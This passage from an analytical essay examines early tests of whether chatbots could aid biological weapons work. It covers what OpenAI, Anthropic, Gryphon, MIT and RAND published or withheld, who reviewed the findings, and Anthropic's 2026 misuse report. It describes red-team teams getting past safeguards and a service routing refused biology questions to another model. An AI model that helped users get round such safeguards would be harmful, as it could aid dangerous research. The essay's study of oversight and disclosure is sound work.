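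People in the network could also have influenced Anthropic's choice of biology for its first project on national security risks, even if the company then found Gryphon through an ordinary search. Open Philanthropy was treating pandemics and AI as related problems years before ChatGPT, and Amodei had advised the foundation while he was at OpenAI. Someone who spent time with its staff would probably have heard about both dangers. But Amodei, a biophysicist, could also have thought of biology on his own.

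## What the testers withheld, and why

Many gaps in the record of the early tests exist because the testers chose not to publish details. To check a claim that a chatbot gave dangerous help, a reader needs the question, the answer and an expert's reasons for marking it right or wrong, all of which an attacker could also use. Most information hazards pose this problem, but a good test makes it worse by singling out the knowledge that matters most.

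Publishing a chatbot's scores may be more dangerous than publishing its answers, because a novice could use a list of the questions it nearly always got right to decide which answers to trust. Accuracy on each question was the most informative figure Gryphon could have published, but for this reason it was also one of the riskiest to print alongside the questions.

### What each group published

| Source | Published | Withheld | Who saw the rest | Reason given |
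|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4 | Summary of findings, one harmless example on biology | The testers' other questions and answers on weapons | OpenAI staff; testers saw their own work | To inform honest readers without informing attackers |
| Anthropic on Claude | General conclusions, hours of work | Questions, answers and scores | Gryphon; officials and other developers heard details | The details were "highly sensitive" |
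| Casagrande's Senate statement | Types of question, general results | Questions, answers and scores | Gryphon and the developers it worked with | He gave only what he could share publicly |
| MIT classroom exercise | Names of four viruses, summary of the chatbots' help | Unclear, since the class kept no detailed records | Only the class saw the conversations | The risk of publishing was "tolerable" |
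| RAND | Every team's scores, edited excerpts from chats | Names of the chatbots, the full plans, ways round safeguards | Judges saw the plans; researchers saw the chat logs | To avoid misjudging particular products and helping attackers |

OpenAI was more cautious about weapons than about other subjects. Gaulkin noted that the company published samples of the testers' requests and GPT-4's replies on hate speech and disinformation, but gave few specific examples on weapons. But after its experiment with 100 people, OpenAI said that "online resources and databases have more dangerous content than we realized", according to Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. Some of the answers it withheld in 2023 may therefore have been no worse than what a search engine would find.

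Mouton and colleagues at RAND described four of the most troubling chatbot replies, three about biological agents and one about evading restrictions on drones. They called these replies "unfortunate" and reserved "harmful" for anything that would substantially increase the danger. They printed excerpts because similar information was already online, some of it on government health pages, and edited the prompts to hide how the teams had got past the safeguards. But a chatbot can make public information more useful by collecting and simplifying it, which was OpenAI's main worry about GPT-4.

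RAND did not name the chatbots because Mouton and colleagues did not want single examples to give readers a false idea of how risky or how good a particular product was. Walsh objected that researchers need the names to find out whether other models, or the same model tested again, give similar results. The anonymity also protected the developer of chatbot B, which was the more forthcoming of the two chatbots. RAND thanked the AI companies for access but did not say whether they had asked for anonymity.

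The MIT group defended its openness by arguing that the viruses within reach were unlikely to cause a pandemic. But Soice and colleagues expected scientists to identify a more dangerous virus, and the weaknesses they described in chatbots' safeguards and in the checks on DNA orders would be just as useful to someone with that virus. Their other argument, that publicity would help get the weaknesses fixed, is stronger. But computer security researchers often warn a product's maker privately and publish only after a repair, and the MIT paper doesn't mention any such warning to the AI companies or DNA suppliers.

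### Whether secrecy served the companies

A company that withholds its evidence asks the public to trust its account of its own product. Mouton and colleagues observed that much of the expertise needed to assess these threats is inside AI companies, which makes it harder for the public to judge whether the technology is safe. Biden's 2023 executive order did little to change this, because it required companies to report their test results to the government but not to the public.

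A company's interests could distort its findings in either direction. Reassuring results help sell a chatbot, while alarming ones can make it look powerful and support rules that would burden competitors. In its July 2023 post, Anthropic warned about models with openly available weights, which some of its competitors release but it does not. That doesn't make the warning wrong, and Esvelt's group, which had no chatbot to sell, reached a similar conclusion three months later.

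Anthropic had good reason to withhold Gryphon's questions, which might have helped attackers, but that danger was a poor reason to withhold nearly all the numbers. Anthropic could have published the share of questions Claude answered correctly, or how much the changes in training reduced harmful answers, without revealing the questions. RAND published its scores without publishing the plans.

To address the problem of trust, Anthropic called in its July post for new, impartial organisations to test models for national security risks, with safeguards for sensitive information. Amodei had told senators the day before that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and government security experts, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

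Part of this checking could take little work. If a company had marked 400 answers and one in ten of its marks were wrong, a trusted specialist who re-marked a random 40 would have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of finding no errors (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). Judging whether the company asked the right questions is harder, because it takes knowledge comparable to Gryphon's, and Gryphon was already working for the companies.

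### Who checked the 2023 results

There is no public sign that an outsider checked Anthropic's results in this way. Amodei did not say that any of the officials he briefed had read the answers. People at a briefing can ask questions, but the company chooses what to show them. Gryphon's specialists did read the answers, but they could not serve as independent reviewers because they were Anthropic's contractors and had written the questions.

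Fourteen people commented on drafts of OpenAI's system card. They could tell OpenAI whether its account was clear and sensible, but there is no sign that they saw the testers' records. A reviewer of the MIT test would have had little to examine beyond the groups' own reports.

RAND's study received the most outside scrutiny. Of the four judges from outside RAND and Gryphon, two worked in biotechnology investment, one was a retired senior military officer, and one served in a campus police department. Mouton and colleagues named their three peer reviewers: Li Ang Zhang, who worked at RAND; Osonde Osoba, an adjunct researcher there; and James Michael Gilmore, who had directed operational testing at the Defense Department. Bruce Hoffman, a Georgetown professor and RAND adjunct, also reviewed the report in detail.

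It is unclear whether these reviewers read the plans or the chat logs. RAND could have shown them the material without government clearance, since the study used no classified information.

### Anthropic's disclosure process

In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic was also piloting a "responsible disclosure process" with other AI companies to share information on biological and similar risks. In a post the next day, Anthropic described a broader scheme in which AI developers and "other stakeholders" could report risks and ways to reduce them, and invited interested groups to get in touch.

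It is unclear what happened to the pilot. When Anthropic announced the process, it did not name any participants or say what they had to report or how quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the 2025 laboratory trial, may have taken over some of this work.

The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security and only partly fits biology. A software company can usually fix a flaw, after which publishing the details does less harm. But the usual safety training doesn't remove a model's knowledge of virology, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. There may never be a safe time to publish, so a disclosure process for biology could remain private indefinitely.

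By 2026 Anthropic was regularly sharing information with competitors and governments about users it suspected of misusing its models. The 2023 pilot had been meant to cover what models could do and how to make them safer. A developer needs both kinds of information, because knowing who the suspicious users are does not tell it which abilities to test for.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's 2023 post on biology gave readers little to dispute except its conclusions. The company's later reporting on biology was more detailed, and by 2026 it included average scores and counts of critical errors from trials. The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on sabotage by AI systems also divides its argument into separate claims and gives reasons for each, which makes it easier for critics to dispute a particular step.

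Outside organisations were also publishing tests of newer systems. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological software. This could reduce the expertise people need to use it. The researchers recommended testing how well agents could design things with these tools. One of the researchers, Ella Guest, had also worked on RAND's 2023 exercise.

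Better models may also make it harder to withhold information effectively. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI systems might help users recreate abilities that developers removed from specialised biological tools. Gryphon's workshops raised a similar concern in 2023 about details cut from sensitive scientific papers. A description in a test report that was vague enough to be safe in 2023 might likewise give a much more capable model enough to work out the missing details.

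### The September 2026 misuse report

The earlier reports described tests, but in September 2026 Anthropic published evidence about what real users had done. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and work on conventional weapons. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons.

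The section on biology describes five cases.

| Subject of the research | Claude's part in it |
|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Safeguards blocked a grant application; Claude later helped to edit research documents |
| Bird flu's adaptation to mammals | Anthropic's weakest models gave limited, mostly clerical help |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour |
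| Toxins from venomous animals | Claude helped to build a catalogue and a system for improving the toxins |
| Redesigning several toxins | Claude helped with the research and with progress reports |

The users in these cases were working scientists, while the 2023 tests had mostly been about novices. Anthropic explained that its 2025 models were far from able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, so it had aimed their safeguards mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It could no longer give the same assurance about its newest models. The filters let most of the toxin work through because Anthropic had not designed them to stop research on new compounds, which might become medicines or poisons.

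News headlines about "blocked" efforts made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, wrote that Anthropic had blocked all the attempts in the case of the mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic did block the original requests and ban the accounts, but the scientists had reached Claude through a service whose operator was back within days. The operator then arranged for another company's model to answer the biology questions that Claude would refuse. A user refused by one developer can go to a competitor, which is a strong argument for sharing warnings. Anthropic told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found.

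In 2023 Anthropic withheld details because they were sensitive. In 2026 its reason was to protect the scientists. It did not claim that they intended harm, but it thought that naming them or their laboratories could put them in danger. It said it was also withholding the countries, biological agents and techniques involved, though it named several of the viruses.

Anthropic disclosed more elsewhere in the report. It said that users working on conventional weapons were in China, Russia and Yemen, and it accused Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek by name of copying Claude's abilities. Its greater caution about biology is reasonable, since the same experiment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. But this caution prevents outsiders from checking the most serious details, such as Anthropic's statement that a military institute was to carry out the work on the mosquito-borne virus.

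Two outside specialists reviewed the report before its release, according to The New York Times. Andrew Weber, of the Council on Strategic Risks, had overseen nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Defense Department. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, had overseen a review of national biosecurity preparedness and briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The newspaper did not say whether they had read the users' conversations with Claude or only Anthropic's account of them. No comparable review of Anthropic's 2023 post is on record.

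Weber went further than Anthropic, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research on the mosquito-borne virus into a weapon. Weber may have seen evidence that Anthropic left out, or he may have drawn a stronger conclusion from the same report.

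Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, objected that the country was relying on AI companies to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction. The public also relies on them to decide what to disclose. Anthropic presented the five cases as illustrations and said a separate search of 30 days of activity had found about 35 research projects associated with hostile states' institutions, most of which it described as ordinary civilian science. Without access to the rest, outsiders cannot tell how typical the five cases are.

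## How far the surviving records can show who acted first

OpenAI and Anthropic control what they publish, which limits what anyone can establish about how the early tests began. Neither company is known to have released an email, contract or planning paper from the months when it decided to test whether its chatbot could help with biological weapons. The evidence consists of what the companies announced and what their contractors and testers have told officials, reporters and podcast hosts.

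### What each kind of source can show

A developer's own document, written soon after the events, is good evidence of what the company did and when. OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that it had "reached out" to its testers, and more than 50 people could have contradicted it. Such documents are weaker evidence of motives. In July 2023 Anthropic called biology a test project but did not explain the choice. In September 2025 it gave two reasons for its concern: a virus could spread far beyond its first victims, and cheaper DNA and standard laboratory kits had made materials easier to get. These are good reasons, but they may only explain why the company kept working on biology. Someone there could have first chosen the subject for a more practical reason, such as knowing a specialist who could help.

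As a contractor, Casagrande would know who made the first approach, so his statement that Anthropic came to Gryphon is direct evidence on that point. But he also had an interest in keeping his clients, who included several leading AI companies when he told the Senate that he was "cheered" by the attention such companies were giving to the danger. His description of RAND's results suggests that he could also be wrong about details.

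Amodei told senators on 25 July 2023 that Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for the previous six months, according to The Washington Times (2023). That puts the start in late January, close to Casagrande's date of February. Both men were describing when the work began, so Anthropic probably approached Gryphon before that, in January 2023 or late 2022. Graham had joined Anthropic in November and could have made the approach, though nobody has said that he did.

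Acknowledgements show who took part but seldom what they did, and they can leave people out. Andrew White, the chemical engineer who tested GPT-4, has said that OpenAI also asked Glen Hocky, a chemist at New York University, to test it. The two had been using a language model to write code for molecular simulations. Hocky is not among the 41 testers OpenAI thanked. He may have declined, or he may have tested the model anonymously. A biosecurity specialist could also have tested it anonymously.

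Press interviews record people's memories while they are fresh, but reporters can interview only those willing to talk. None of the 14 testers Murgia listed was a biologist. The testers Gaulkin contacted disclosed no details of specific tests, and the OpenAI researchers who had run the testing on weapons were unavailable. White did talk, which is partly why chemistry is so prominent in accounts of GPT-4's testing.

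News organisations can have their own interests. The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright when it published the story naming ChatGPT as the source of the recipe for the White House box. It disclosed the lawsuit, and there is no sign that the dispute affected its reporting.

### Later recollections, court exhibits and a CV

White gave the most useful recollection in The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*, though he was speaking about two years after the testing and may have misremembered details. He said that some people at OpenAI were thinking about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and looked for anyone working on both language models and chemistry, but found very few. White had co-written an article on the subject and shared it on Twitter, and OpenAI asked him to take part. He hesitated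 over the date before settling on August 2022, the month in which OpenAI said it began recruiting.

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's staff were interested in these weapons before they chose the testers. It also suggests why they found a chemist, since a search in 2022 for people who worked on both language models and virology might have found no one. White did not say who at OpenAI first raised these risks. He recalled that "nobody knew what they were doing", which would be surprising if a biodefense organisation had given the company a detailed plan.

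White's opinion of GPT-4 changed twice during the testing. He was alarmed at first, because the model gave convincing steps for making nerve gas. Then he traced the atoms from one step to the next and realised that it had invented the chemistry. By early November he thought the worry was unfounded, but he changed his mind again around the end of the year, after connecting the model to chemistry tools. Murgia's article, which opened with his new nerve agent, appeared the following April and would have been very different if a reporter had interviewed him in October instead.

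White has also described a second way the subject reached the White House, through ChemCrow, a system he helped build that connects a language model to chemistry software. According to the notes to Latent Space's *Automating Science*, a 2026 interview with him, the ChemCrow paper led to a White House briefing and to meetings with "three-letter agencies", meaning intelligence and security services. The agencies asked how such a system would change the time a country needs to develop nuclear weapons. In this account, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, presented the paper to President Biden, though White probably heard about this from others.

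The podcast notes date ChemCrow to March 2023, but the paper came out in April, the same month Casagrande briefed officials. The one-month error matters because it could reverse the order of the two events. Bloomberg's reporter, who had spoken to people at Casagrande's briefing, thought the early briefings had started the government's work on biological risk. White says ChemCrow did much to alarm the White House. Both accounts could be right, because each witness knew best the event he had been involved in.

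Emails released in court don't depend on anyone's memory, but lawyers select them to suit their case. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to trial in April 2026 over whether the company had abandoned its founding mission. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists exhibits that include many emails from 2015 to 2018 about who would fund and control OpenAI. In June 2015 Altman suggested Dustin Moskovitz as one of five people to govern OpenAI, almost two years before Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, made its grant to the company. That October Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. So OpenAI's founders were thinking about dangerous releases from the start, but no exhibit is known to concern the decision to test for biological weapons.

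The trial came closer to the tests when it turned to GPT-4's deployment in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that this deployment was one of the concerns that led the board to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023. But that dispute was about releasing the model and had no clear connection with the choice of subjects for testing. The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reports that the judge had warned lawyers not to turn the case into a debate over AI safety. That warning may help explain why so little about the tests came out.

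The CV of Anthropic's Logan Graham, released by Congress, lists a 2020 paper he co-wrote on how AI developers could support their claims about safety. Among other things, it recommended red teaming. His co-authors included Gretchen Krueger, who later helped lead the work on GPT-4's system card, and Andrew Lohn, who tested the model. People who later worked on the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore endorsed red teaming two years before either company began the tests. The paper was about AI as a whole, so it does not explain why both companies chose biology.

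### The missing records

| Record | What it could settle | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first messages to Gryphon, and their contract | When Anthropic made contact, what it paid, and whether anyone had recommended the firm | Private; Gryphon's copies may have passed to Deloitte |
| OpenAI's planning papers from 2022 | Who proposed biology, and why | Private, unless a court or an inquiry obtains them |
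| Anthropic's planning papers from late 2022 | The same | The same |
| White House visitor logs | The date of Casagrande's briefing and who hosted it | Biden's White House published its logs, but left out some sensitive visits |
| National Security Council papers on the briefing | What officials heard and what they did next | The public cannot request them until January 2030, and some could stay closed for longer |
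| GPT-4 testers' notes on biology | Who asked the questions, and what they were | OpenAI and the testers hold them |

The planning papers would be the most valuable because they could help show who had the idea, which is the part of initiation with the weakest evidence. The visitor logs would be much less useful, since an entry for Casagrande would confirm that he was there but not whether Claude or ChatGPT had supplied the recipe.

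A good meeting record from 2022 would also help. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the agenda and full list of participants for its November 2023 meeting. The list includes White House officials, AI company staff, officials from five federal departments, and employees of Gryphon, MIT and RAND. By then the AI companies and the biosecurity specialists clearly knew one another. A similar list from a year earlier might show whether anyone from Anthropic had met Gryphon's staff before Anthropic hired the firm, but it would not show whether they had discussed a test.

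Some of the people who could fill these gaps, including David Relman, have signed confidentiality agreements. Others keep quiet for different reasons. For example, a Midwestern scientist who got a long protocol for a pandemic virus from a Google chatbot asked The New York Times not to name him because he feared professional reprisals.

### Why the first visible act may not be the first

The order in which tests became public differs from the order in which they began.

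| Event | Began | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert testing of GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Gryphon's work with Anthropic | February 2023 | July 2023 | 5 months |
| MIT classroom exercise | Spring 2023 | June 2023 | Under 3 months |
| White House demonstration | April 2023 | August 2024 | 16 months |

The MIT exercise was published before Anthropic's project, although Gryphon had started work on Anthropic's first. More confidential work tended to take longer to become public. Esvelt's group needed nobody's permission to publish the MIT exercise, but the White House demonstration stayed private until a reporter uncovered it after the end of 2023.

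OpenAI's testing is the earliest known expert test of a chatbot for help with biological weapons, but there could have been an earlier one that remains secret. A developer might have asked a few biologists to try a model in 2021, found nothing alarming and never mentioned it, since a weak model's failure to explain virology would hardly have seemed worth announcing.

### Starting a test and changing whether it happened

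Starting a test can make little difference if someone else would have run a similar one a few weeks later. It may also affect the timing or quality of testing. For example, if OpenAI had left biology out of its testing, outside specialists would probably have had to wait for GPT-4's release in March 2023, and could then have tested only the version with safeguards.

Some testing would almost certainly have happened without the companies. Gaulkin reported that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers in various fields posted their informal attempts to get dangerous information out of it. The MIT exercise is stronger evidence, because Soice and colleagues needed no help from any company. Esvelt did not need OpenAI's example either, though he may have read its system card before the class met.

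The dates also suggest that Anthropic did not simply copy OpenAI. Gryphon began work in February 2023, a month before OpenAI published the system card, so Anthropic could not have got the idea from it. Anthropic might have heard about the testing privately, since some of its founders had worked at OpenAI and dozens of people had tried the model by then. If it did not, the two companies chose the same subject independently within about six months of each other, which would be good evidence that such tests would have happened anyway.

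Biodefense specialists were also asking about the misuse of AI before OpenAI began its tests. Semafor mentions scientists who used AI to generate thousands of potentially lethal chemicals. They worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, and published their results in March 2022. A Swiss government laboratory for defense against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had prompted the work by inviting the company to speak about how its drug-discovery software could be misused. The software was not a chatbot and the weapons were chemical, but the case shows that a biodefense body could prompt a test of this kind without a safety-motivated AI lab. Nobody has shown that such a body was planning a similar test of language models in 2022.

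Later events are harder to interpret. Anthropic observed in 2025 that every safety framework published by a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk. Each company might have reached that view independently, but by then they had OpenAI's and Anthropic's examples to follow, and the White House had been pressing them on the subject since 2023. Science|Business reported after the MIT exercise that biologists wanted a larger role in testing AI models. The exercise may have created some of that demand.

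Refusals would be especially informative. If Gryphon had offered to test other companies' models in 2022 and they had all declined, Anthropic's decision to hire it would have mattered a great deal. Casagrande mentioned no refusals, but he had good reason not to embarrass possible clients, and a company that had declined would probably not have publicized it. If, for illustration, a refusal had a one in ten chance of becoming public, someone who initially thought a refusal was as likely as not should still put the probability at about 47 per cent after finding no trace of one (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

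Anthropic's decision may have mattered more for the tests that followed. Amodei's testimony, which drew on Gryphon's findings, gave RAND one reason to run its study, and Gryphon then worked on both that study and OpenAI's experiment with 100 people. Without the work on Claude, RAND and OpenAI might still have run their studies, but probably later, or with specialists who had less experience questioning chatbots.
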